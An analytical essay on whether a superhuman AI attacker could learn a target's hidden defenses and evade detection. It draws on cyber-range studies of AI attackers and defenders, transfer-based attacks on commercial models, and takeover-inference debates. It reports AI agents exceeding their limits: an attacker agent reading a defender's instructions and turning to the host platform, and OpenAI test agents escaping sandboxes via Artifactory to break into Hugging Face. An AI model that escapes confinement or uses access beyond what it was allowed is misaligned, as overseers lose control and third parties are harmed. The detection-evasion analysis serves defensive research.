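Reading the code produced the most reports of high or critical severity, but an experienced engineer rejected or downgraded many of them. Some problems were less serious than reported, and others were impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design compromises, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code, which the model had failed to check. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could pick out the reports that mattered.

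Both kinds of probing uncovered a flaw that AISI hadn't known about. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in *tokens*, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. The entire project used less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding staff time.

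The difference between the methods is consistent with the results from public code. OpenAI's agents could run Linux, and they reproduced three-quarters of the flaws they suspected. AISI's code reviewer only read the code, so it couldn't test its suspicions. A more capable model would presumably make fewer false reports, because it would notice more often that another part of the code already prevents a problem. But code alone may not show how the running system is configured.

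AISI had two monitoring systems in place. The basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and had sensors on individual machines, correctly flagged some of the agent's aggressive behavior as abnormal, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging copy.

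With only the basic system, the effective alarm rate would have been zero for everything the agent did. The rate for the advanced system depends on whether staff would have acted on its warnings in time, and AISI doesn't report testing that. AISI also doesn't say whether the advanced system flagged the five-step attack itself or only other attempts.

An outside attacker would have neither AISI's private code nor its staging copy, so it would have to make its attempts on the live platform, where each one could set off the better system. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what an insider, or an attacker that had stolen a very good copy, could learn in private. Such an attacker may already be able to find an obscure route through a defended system with trivial effort.

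### Rehearsing on a substitute

Few attackers have an exact copy of their target, but a similar system may be good enough. Researchers have studied this with AI models that interpret images. An attacker can cause such a model to misidentify a picture by making changes that people barely notice. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to prepare such a picture when the target's inner workings are secret. In a *query-based* attack, the attacker sends pictures to the target and learns from its outputs. In a *transfer-based* attack, the attacker develops the picture on a substitute model that they control, then uses it on the target.

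Early transfer-based attacks used several substitute models at once, so that the picture would depend less on the quirks of any one model. They were often much less effective on an unfamiliar model than on the models used to prepare them. *ADVEDM* (2025) still found this gap. The success of two attacks fell by roughly 20% and 30% when the researchers moved from models they partly knew to commercial models they knew nothing about.

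A later attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They prepared it on substitute models, without sending the commercial models anything. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same substitutes, and the best of the six earlier methods they tested was 11.6 percentage points behind the new attack.

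An attacker that could rehearse a break-in this well would succeed 77% of the time, even if every failure got it caught. Five such break-ins in a row would all succeed only 27% of the time. Better rehearsal might raise these odds, but a long plan requires the substitute to be accurate at every stage.

Attackers that query the real model risk detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes defenses that look for accounts sending many similar pictures, since a query-based attack usually needs them. These defenses can raise false alarms over harmless pictures that resemble each other, such as stills from a security camera. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that a leading detector never caught, so the risk depends on both the attack and the detector.

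The success of a transfer-based attack depends heavily on the choice of substitute. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that attacks carry over better when the substitute processes images similarly to the target, and that a strong mismatch limits them. Nie and colleagues chose freely available substitutes and found that their image representations overlap with those of larger models. A standard WordPress site suits an attacker even better, because a copy the attacker sets up can be identical to the target. But two company networks may contain the same products and still differ in every setting that matters to an intruder.

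### What a copy leaves out

*Local configuration* is often the first thing missing from a copy of the target. TrustedSec argues that discussions of AI hacking tend to overlook whether the attacker can reach a flaw, which may be on an internal network or in a feature that few people switch on. Organizations also accumulate years of overlapping security products and exceptions, and may enforce a rule in one department while only recording violations of it in another. TrustedSec expects AI to make the resulting gaps easier to find. That is plausible, but an attacker working on a copy can't find exceptions that the copy doesn't include.

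In Kues's experience, models sometimes "cheat" by assuming unlikely settings or conditions that no attacker could bring about, so he told the model that its attack had to work on a typical WordPress site. That instruction is enough for an attacker that will accept any of millions of websites, because many of them are typical, but it helps less if the attacker needs to enter one particular laboratory, whose systems may be unusual.

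Private code is another obstacle for an outsider. AISI's code reviewer could search the institute's own code only because AISI gave it access. But an AI that a company uses to write software may already have permission to read that company's code, and perhaps its settings. A hostile AI with that access could learn a lot about its own developer without making any suspicious requests, though it would know much less about everyone else.

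*Credentials* present a different difficulty because a copy can show exactly how a login system works without containing the password or key that opens the real one. TrustedSec notes that even a perfectly written deceptive email can't make a physical security key release its secret. An attacker could avoid needing the credential by finding a flaw in the login system itself, just as the WordPress attack avoided the need for an administrator's password. Otherwise it must get the credential from the person or device that holds it, which usually means making contact.

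A copy also doesn't include the people on watch. An attacker can buy many of the same security products as its target and study how they detect suspicious activity, but that won't reveal whether the night shift is short-staffed, which warnings the team has started to ignore, or whether an engineer is looking into something odd she noticed yesterday.

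## Can a superior model of the world reveal hidden defenses?

An attacker can sometimes deduce facts that its model of the target leaves out. Suppose a laboratory's published accounts show that it pays two full-time guards. If each works 40 hours a week, they can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours. The attacker can therefore conclude, without going near the building, that nobody is guarding it for at least 88 hours a week. It doesn't yet know which hours those are, and it will be wrong if the laboratory also uses an outside security firm.

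Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to take such deductions very far, while his critics argue that some facts leave too little evidence for any mind to deduce them.

### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the case for inference with a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by today's standards, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and scientists treat each change as one bit of a message. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which they study for ten years before a second message arrives. By the fifth message they can predict almost exactly what they will see, because they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Over the following millennia they learn that their own world is a simulation on a computer in that universe, run by the senders, who aren't very bright. Three days after the first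 conversation, in the senders' time, they have talked their way onto the senders' internet and started building nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The humans in the story decide not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case they shut themselves down by accident. They deduce the senders' physics and make guesses about their psychology by watching, but they learn the rest through conversation. Breaking into the senders' computers is difficult only because it has to look innocent. So the story's superintelligence still needs contact to learn about the particular minds it faces, and it relies on disguise as well as deduction.

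*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, disputes the claim that webcam footage would be enough. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder, so no video of falling apples could isolate that attraction. To measure the force between objects, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball and shielded his apparatus from the wind. More footage wouldn't help much, since the 21st frame of a falling apple shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't. The physicist concludes that even a very clever observer needs observations that are "fit for purpose".

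Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering general relativity, and one reader of the physicist's essay argues that a superintelligence might find that theory at least as simple as Newton's. But an attacker gains little from considering a hypothesis without evidence for it. A burglar can imagine that the back window is unlocked, but he needs evidence that favors that window over the others.

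### Why many defenses are easy to guess

Organizations rarely design their defenses from scratch. They buy products from the same few companies, keep many of the default settings, copy their security policies from templates, and hire people who learned the job somewhere similar. Auditors and insurers push them toward the same checklists, and businesses that accept card payments have to follow a published security standard. An attacker that knows an organization's size, age and industry can therefore predict many of its defenses before reading anything else about it.

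Public records such as job advertisements add detail. A contract notice may show when the organization bought its alarm system. Employees' posts about the office party show which evening the building will be half empty. A human investigator can piece together such clues about one target in a few weeks. A superintelligence could do it for every organization on Earth and compare them. For example, it might notice from years of break-in reports that clients of a certain auditor tend to pass their inspections and then stop testing their backup alarms.

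Facts that seem private can also leave traces in unexpected places. Security researchers have recovered a secret encryption key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with it. The light flickered slightly as the phone did its calculations. Few phone owners would have thought to guard a speaker light, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people underestimate how much their surroundings reveal.

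Still, an attacker can know about a defense, such as a bank vault, without being able to get past it. The attacker needs a gap, and when organizations follow the same template, gaps arise in two ways. The template itself may have a hole, which every organization that uses it will share. A superintelligence could probably find such a hole by reasoning, and could confirm it on a copy. Alternatively, one organization may have departed from the template, perhaps because somebody propped open a fire door in hot weather. Knowing the habits that make defenses predictable is much less help in finding these departures.

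### The information argument

Probability theory sets an exact limit on what anyone can deduce. Let X be the open route and Y everything the attacker has observed. The attacker's best guess is whichever route has the highest probability given Y. If X and Y are independent, then for every route x

P(X = x | Y) = P(X = x)

The observations don't change any of the probabilities, so the attacker's best guess is no more likely to be right than before. This holds however intelligent the attacker is, because more intelligence can only help it calculate the probabilities given the observations, which are the same as the probabilities it started with.

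Suppose a building has sixteen possible ways in, each equally likely to be the only open one. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time. If the attacker finds a planning document that rules out eight routes and a maintenance contract that rules out four more, a guess among the remaining four is right 25% of the time. The attacker could also try the routes in turn. If each miss has a 10% chance of ending the search, it finds the opening 86% of the time with four candidates, compared with 51% with all sixteen.

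If nothing in the two documents distinguishes the last four routes, a brilliant attacker does no better than a competent one. The attacker would need two more clues of the same quality to be certain. In general, k yes-or-no facts can multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most 2^k.

Real clues usually help less than this. If the maintenance contract has a one in four chance of being out of date, and an outdated contract points to the wrong half of the remaining routes, the best guess is right 18.75% of the time instead of 25%. The attacker learns nothing new from a press release that describes the planning document, and still has eight candidates. The physicist objects to the webcam for the same reason, since a thousand records can contain very little information if they all reflect the same fact.

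Yudkowsky accepts the argument, writing in the story's commentary that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He would object to how readily people assume that there is no correlation. For the argument to apply, the open route has to be independent of everything the attacker has observed, including facts that nobody has ever connected with it. Plenty of people hide a spare key under the nearest flowerpot, so a homeowner who does the same may be predictable even if she feels that she chose the spot at random. Defenders sometimes randomize on purpose, for example by rolling a die and keeping the result secret, so that the attacker has no habit to exploit.

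The answer therefore depends on how many facts about defenses are independent of what an attacker can see. A more intelligent attacker will find connections that people miss, so its guesses may be far better than anyone expects, but it can't infer facts that are independent of what it sees.

### Chaos, and what nobody wrote down

Some facts may be out of reach because they concern the future of an unpredictable system. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that superintelligence has limits because some systems are *chaotic*, meaning that tiny uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Forecasters can predict the weather fairly well for a few days, for example, but after about ten days their simulations are less accurate than the historical averages for that place.

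Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing between three round bumpers on a frictionless table. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Even if a player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty grows to 2.4 centimeters after twelve bounces. This is more than the radius of a bumper, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the starting position five times as precisely lets the player predict only one more bounce, and quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring much more precisely than the width of an atom. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than a human, but it would do no better at the twentieth.

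The same may be true of some human behavior. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on nerve cells and brains and finds both chaotic and orderly activity at almost every scale. It concludes that some of what a brain does can't be predicted even a second ahead, even with the best possible knowledge of that brain. Other behavior, such as a colleague's habit of eating lunch at noon, is predictable long in advance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that statistics about behavior can be reliable even when predictions of individual acts are not. It suggests that rules of thumb might even predict people better than a detailed simulation of their neurons, just as historical averages predict next month's weather better than a detailed simulation does.

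Critics reply that this argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that humans plan successfully in the same chaotic world by relying on its regular parts. Nobody has shown that humans have already found most of the regularities. The essay also notes that some chaotic systems become predictable when someone controls them. A double pendulum, for example, swings erratically when left alone but stands upright if its base vibrates fast enough.

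Heninger observes that skilled pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the bumpers. He takes this as evidence of a limit on skill. A reader discussing his essay on the forum LessWrong replied that control usually consists of avoiding unpredictable situations. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point about the weather. People try to forecast it better, but they also build things that work in any weather.

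These replies are convincing about intelligence in general. An attacker that can't predict when a guard will look up from his phone can pick an entrance that has no guard. But if it wants to *control* the guard, say by having someone call him at the right moment, it has to make contact. AI Impacts notes that controlling a chaotic system takes repeated corrections, each made before the last error grows too large. Each correction gives the target another chance to notice something. An attacker can therefore work around what it can't predict, but sometimes only by giving up the safety of passive reconnaissance.

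Chaos also has little to do with most defenses. A bolted door is usually still bolted the next day, and predicting that doesn't require simulating a brain. More often, the attacker is ignorant because it has no access to the evidence. Suppose an engineer disconnects a sensor because it keeps beeping, and doesn't mention it to anyone. The only evidence that the sensor is disconnected may be in the room with it. A superintelligence could estimate how often engineers do this, and perhaps which kinds of engineer do it, but it still wouldn't know whether this particular sensor was connected.

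Other facts don't exist yet. If a committee will decide next week whether to replace the alarm system, an attacker planning for next month can only estimate how the members will vote. The estimate may be very accurate if the committee always takes the cheapest offer, and much less accurate if two members are undecided.

### How well AI predicts people and institutions

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence of how much a better thinker can predict from public information. Entrants estimate the probability of events, such as an American state restricting data center construction, and are scored on accuracy. Those with the best records are called superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead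 as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The superforecasters could see about five times as far ahead, but their accuracy still depended on how distant the event was.

AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, and quickly, on ForecastBench, a test to which the Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding new questions. The test uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that AI would draw level in late 2026. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened.

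That comparison is indirect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and AI systems are now answering different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in their reputation, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed several such comparisons and found that none had ruled out both luck and the possibility that the AI had seen leaked answers.

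The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' average lead per question fell from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of other entrants, according to Hindustan Times.

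Recent progress in AI forecasting is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges that the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. AI systems have used public information to reproduce most of whatever insight those questions seemed to require.

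It is harder to tell how much further they could go. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prediction-market prices they were given with some of the questions. Of the 527 forecasters with enough completed questions to test, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None beat the price once Dominus allowed for a few looking good by luck.

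A market price already combines what many traders know, so a forecaster can beat it only by noticing something that the traders missed. Perhaps the public evidence on these questions contained little more than the traders had found, or perhaps today's AI is not good enough to find the rest. There are some hints that the second explanation is right. Hindustan Times reports that one forecasting company's AI had gained 6% since June by betting on questions where it thought the market was wrong, and that a developer at another had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But when a very large number of people gamble, the most successful will look skilled even if they were only lucky.

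Some of the improvement comes from better evidence as well as better reasoning. For instance, the startup Mantic gives its AI access to paywalled datasets that standard models can't easily read. One such dataset might help an attacker more than a lot of extra reasoning.

Even the superforecasters were left with considerable uncertainty. Their Brier score of about 0.08 is roughly what a forecaster would get by giving the likelier outcome a 91% chance every time and being right 91% of the time. A takeover plan that depended on several predictions of that quality would fail quite often. A superintelligence would presumably be more accurate, and would choose a plan that relied on easy predictions where it could. But a defender's secrets are hard to predict partly because the defender is trying to hide them, whereas nobody was hiding the answers to the tournament questions.

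Forecasting tournaments are also an imperfect test because they cover events that haven't happened, while most defenses already exist and may have left evidence. A superintelligence could therefore be much better at deducing an organization's current alarm system than at predicting next year's election result. None of these tournaments tested whether an AI could correctly describe an organization's hidden defenses from public records.

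### Which defenses inference can reach

Inference can reveal defenses that follow from public information. A laboratory with two guards can't keep one on duty at all hours, and a superintelligence would see thousands of constraints like this that people overlook. It would probably know which products the laboratory uses, which rules it has to follow and roughly how many people answer its alarms. It would also know the weaknesses of any design that thousands of organizations share. Keeping such defenses secret gives very little protection against a superintelligence, although the defenses themselves may still work.

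A superior model of the world can only rank the places where an organization is likely to depart from its own rules. A superintelligence might judge that a hospital that has been through three mergers is more likely to have a forgotten login than the bank next door, or that a laboratory's guards are more likely to be absent on Sunday nights than on Monday mornings. Such rankings could be extremely good, but the attacker would still have to choose between acting on a probability and checking it, and it can often check only by interacting with the target.

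An attacker can't infer a fact that has left no trace in anything it has observed. Examples include a hiding place chosen by die, the engineer's disconnected sensor, a patrol route the guard hasn't yet decided on, and the difference between a real gap and a decoy that the defender has made look identical from outside. More intelligence doesn't reduce the number of such facts, but more access does. If the engineer complained about the beeping in an email and a hostile AI handles the laboratory's email, the AI already knows about the sensor.

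## How often are AI attackers noticed while they search?

An attacker that checks its guesses on the real target may set off an alarm. The best-known test of AI hacking can't show how often this happens, because nobody defends the target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test, which uses a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which researchers try out attackers and defenders. This range imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in six of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the later version also completed a range simulating an industrial control system in three of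 ten attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI warns that its ranges are easier targets than real networks. They have no active defenders and lack many of the usual defensive tools, and an AI isn't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. In the simple model, d is zero, so the attacker can keep trying until it runs out of computing budget. Because of these differences, AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

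AISI planned to use ranges with monitoring and real-time response next, but by late October 2026 no title on its blog announced results from one. Its cloud exercise included monitoring but didn't test whether anyone would respond in time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems can complete some attacks on machines that run defensive software. Three studies in which an AI attacker faced an AI defender provide more detailed evidence.

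### Adding a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was an AI agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and started with little information beyond where to enter. On two networks, one with six machines and one with thirty, it had an hour to capture *flags*, which the designers had placed on the machines to measure how far an intruder got.

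The researchers tried three ways of defending these networks. They put a defender on one machine that the attacker was likely to pass through, put a separate defender on every machine, or gave one central defender control of all the machines.

Guarding a single machine achieved little. On the small network, the attacker went around it and captured four flags instead of six. On the large network, it captured between 18 and 21 of the 30 flags, compared with 20 with no defender. But when defenders covered every machine, either individually or centrally, the attacker captured nothing on either network. The central defender did this on the large network for as little as $1.31. The researchers describe the result as a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, although the attacker had captured only two-thirds of the flags on the large network when it was undefended.

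The defenders won by locking down every machine before the attacker could gain a foothold, not by noticing the attacker, so we can learn little about alarms from these results. On the large network, they made every server unreachable. In the simple model, this amounts to lowering p to almost zero, after which d hardly matters. The score counted only flags, so the defenders lost no points if they also shut out the servers' ordinary users, which few real companies could accept for long.

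In the best results, a much smaller model called alias2-mini blocked the attacker as completely as Opus 4.6 did, even though alias2-mini captured no flags on either network when the researchers used it as an attacker. At least on simple networks, closing gaps may take less skill than exploiting them, which would help defenders who have to rely on a weaker AI than the attacker's.

### Noticed but not stopped

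Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs security exercises for governments and businesses. One imitates a technology company, and the other comes from a military exercise and connects a healthcare provider to a government agency. On these networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and its administrators' passwords.

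| Network | Defender | Time until first detection | Attacker contained? | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | – | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | – | – | 16, including some outside the planned 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | Yes, 16 minutes later | 0 of 15 |
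| Military | alias2-mini | Never | No | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines lost by 45%, from eleven to six, and the attack took about twelve hours instead of four. The attacker still gained control of the network's user accounts. The 45% is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares one attack on the defended network with the more successful of two attacks on the undefended network. The other attack on the undefended network also took six machines, partly because some workstations crashed.

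A system that raises alarms can itself have a security gap. The defender had noticed thousands of failed password guesses, blocked the attacker's address and changed the passwords of the main user accounts. But it left the factory passwords on its own monitoring system, which let the attacker recover one of the new passwords.

When alias2-mini defended the company network, it detected the attacker much earlier but still lost eleven machines, as many as were lost with no defender. It never changed the stolen or guessable passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attack took only about half an hour longer than it had on the undefended network. The effective alarm rate therefore depends on how the defender responds to an alarm as well as on how well it detects attackers.

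On the military network, Opus 4.6 had received 4,157 alerts by the time it identified the attacker. It took another 16 minutes to shut the attacker out, and the attacker tried for the next six hours to get back in but failed. In the earlier calculation, a ten-minute delay gave an attacker a good chance of finding a gap. This attacker had 48 minutes and found none, largely because the defender had used its head start to tighten the firewalls. When alias2-mini took over the defense, it watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack, but strong passwords and other existing protections still kept the attacker out.

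Across these four defended runs, two attackers succeeded after the defender noticed them, and one failed without being noticed. Four runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a detection rate alone can't predict who wins.

All nine researchers work for either CYBER RANGES or Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, but their paper declares no competing interests. Both companies benefit if customers decide they need AI defenders and networks to test them on. According to the paper's summary, alias2-mini detected the attacker in the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times reported in the paper, about 20 minutes and about two hours, differ by a factor of six. The loss of eleven machines is easier to trust because it reflects badly on the researchers' own product.

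### An attacker that was told to be quiet

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had instructed the attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but its scanning and password guessing produced so many alerts that the defenders detected it easily. The researchers acknowledge that their tests therefore probably overestimate how well defenders detect attackers. They leave open whether instructions alone could make today's AI agents realistically stealthy.

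This is the main reason not to apply their detection times to a superhuman attacker, which might follow the same instructions far better and need fewer probes. The noise came partly from ignorance, since an attacker that knew the password would have no reason to guess thousands of times.

The attacker also looked for routes that the designers hadn't meant to include. When defenders blocked it, it turned to the platform that hosted the test and to the defender's own machine, until the researchers declared both out of bounds. In one run, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords, so the defender's precautions no longer made any difference. The researchers put the two agents on separate machines to keep the test fair, but a hostile AI wouldn't be bound by such rules and could try routes that its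 targets aren't defending.

### Twenty more attacks

Most of the same team ran a larger test on the company and military networks two months later, reported in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled intruder, often working for a government, that stays in a network for a long time. Opus 4.6 imitated five APT groups. Each imitation attacked both networks twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini defending, for a total of 20 attacks.

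The researchers count all ten attacks on the company network as successful. The attackers took over between two and eight machines (4.6 on average) with Opus 4.6 defending, and between six and twelve (9.8 on average) with alias2-mini defending. One success is doubtful because the attacker got no further than two firewalls, and the researchers define success as control of the network's accounts or at least three machines. On the military network, the defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all ten attacks, although in one of them the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

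Defenders noticed 17 of the 20 attackers, after anywhere from eight minutes to more than two hours. One of the three they missed gained full control of the company network in 84 minutes. Another made more than 80,000 password guesses on the military network without success. The defenders therefore noticed at least eight of the ten attackers on the company network, but nine of those ten still took over three or more machines.

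Defenders noticed 17 in 20 attacks (85%) at some point over several hours, but the chance that any single probe gives the attacker away is much lower. Suppose an attacker makes 5,000 probes, as several of these attackers did, and has an 85% chance of being noticed overall. If every probe is equally likely to be noticed, each has only about a 0.04% chance of revealing the attacker. An attacker that could reach its goal with 50 such probes would go unnoticed about 98% of the time.

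That calculation is only an illustration. Defenders often respond to the volume of failed guesses, so 50 of them might attract no attention at all. But a few bold actions deep inside a network could be far easier to notice than thousands of guesses at its edge. Still, the calculation shows that defenders can have a high detection rate against a clumsy attacker and a very low one against an attacker that knows where to look.

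Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined who won. The company network let an intruder move freely once inside, while the military network's internal barriers kept every attacker at the network's edge, whichever group it was imitating. The researchers stopped each attack after about six hours, including the defender's head start. They argue that more time would not have changed the outcome because the attackers on the military network were repeating themselves.

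The team's earlier study gives some reason for doubt. The same attacking model needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take over the undefended military network, and after the first four hours it held only three machines. So the network contained a gap before anyone defended it. The defenders may have closed that gap, or the attackers may have stopped before they found it. An AI with no deadline could keep looking for months if its earlier probes hadn't led anyone to act against it.

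### Stronger defenders and better attackers

In *ZERO-APT* (June 2026), Zheng and Zhu varied the defender's strength more systematically. The attacker starts inside a Windows server and has up to twelve rounds to complete a task such as stealing passwords or secretly copying data. After each round, an AI defender inspects the system's activity records and decides whether there has been an intrusion. A third AI judges whether the defender's evidence is good enough.

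The weak defender had to find attacks among a lot of normal activity without any rules for recognizing them. The medium defender had cleaner records and four such rules, and the strong one also had a description of the attacker's usual methods. Zheng and Zhu compared their own attacking system with three others. All four used the model Claude Opus 4.7 but organized its work differently. Claude Code is Anthropic's general programming agent, PentestGPT relies on a person to carry out its suggestions, and Aurora writes a complete plan at the start and can't change it. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 runs.

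| Attacking system | Success against weak defender | Success against medium defender | Success against strong defender | Detection rate of medium defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% | About 32% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% | About 40% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% | About 72% |

Against ZERO-APT, the detection rate was 3.3% for the weak defender, 31.4% for the middle one and 49.1% for the strong one, while the attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 52%. The detection rates exclude rounds when the defender raised no alarm, so the share of all attacks it caught was probably lower. The false alarm rate fell from 47.8% for the weak defender to 2.7% for the strong one, so extra alarms don't explain the attacker's decline.

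Even the strong defender couldn't throw the attacker out. When the defender detected something, the attacker lost that round's gains and could no longer use the same actions. But it could carry on, and it received an explanation of what had gone wrong, which real intruders seldom get.

A rough calculation shows how much this rule matters. If a task takes three rounds, the published detection rates apply to each round independently, and a single detection ends the attack, the attacker would get through about 32% of the time against the medium defender and 13% against the strong one, compared with 77% and 52% in the test. The attacker would do better if the true detection rates are lower, but much of its success in the test depended on nobody acting on the alarms.

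The comparison between attacking systems is more relevant to a superhuman attacker. All four did fairly well against the weak defender, but the systems that adapted best did better than the rest as the defense improved. Aurora's fixed plans succeeded 84 times in 100 against the weak defender and never against the strong one. ZERO-APT also gave the medium defender less to notice than Aurora did. An attacker far better than any of these would presumably be noticed less often and recover better when it was. The size of the improvement is unknown, because the four systems differ in how they are organized, not in how intelligent the underlying model is. The test also involved only two machines and skipped the search for a way in from outside.

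### Carrying the results over to a superhuman attacker

Defenders may be worst at noticing attackers unlike those they have faced before. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested this in an abstract simulation without language models. Its defenders scored much worse against an unfamiliar attacker that had learned its strategy by trial and error. This attacker seems to have favored a particular kind of path through the network, while the familiar attackers had spread their attempts fairly evenly.

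Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, write that defenders know almost nothing about how AI attackers behave or what traces they leave. They think there is likely a "significant detection gap" between AI and conventional attacks, because AI agents can vary their behavior and resemble the legitimate agents that companies increasingly run on their own networks. Records of real attacks can't show how large this gap is, because they include only attacks that someone noticed, such as the campaign against about thirty organizations that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

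Better AI should also improve detection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders use the same models, so progress on one side should bring equivalent progress on the other. That may be true of criminals and companies that buy their models from the same suppliers. In a takeover, however, the attacker would be the most capable AI, and its targets would have to defend themselves with weaker systems or with copies that might share its goals. Today's models are also unreliable defenders. SecurityBrief reports that leading models fell well short of defending a network on their own in a benchmark from the security company Simbian, which was based on real activity records.

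In these tests, the weaker defender, Alias2-mini, could shut out a stronger attacker when it had to lock down every machine on a simple network. But it performed badly on the company network, where it had to judge which of many weaknesses mattered. This suggests that defenders facing a superhuman AI should rely more on closing routes in advance than on outwitting an intruder, though it doesn't show that they could find every route such an AI would find.

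None of these studies measured whether attackers become quieter as their underlying models improve. Researchers could find out by testing successive generations of attackers against the same network and defender, counting the probes each one makes and the alarms it triggers. A steady fall in probes would support Yudkowsky's expectation that intelligence can replace contact with the target.

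## What happens after a probe is noticed?

An alarm offers no protection unless people act on it. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set off a series of warnings before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published timelines, so outsiders can compare each warning with the response to it.

The agents behind the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They could still install software through Artifactory, a package storage service that OpenAI ran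 on its own network. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### From the first sighting to the break-in

The trouble began in training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On May 8, an agent needed files from the internet but couldn't reach it. The agent attacked Artifactory to get them and failed, but stored a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent stored a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By May 26, agents were using what they had shared there to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

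Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents online without permission. OpenAI describes no response to this. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists it among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

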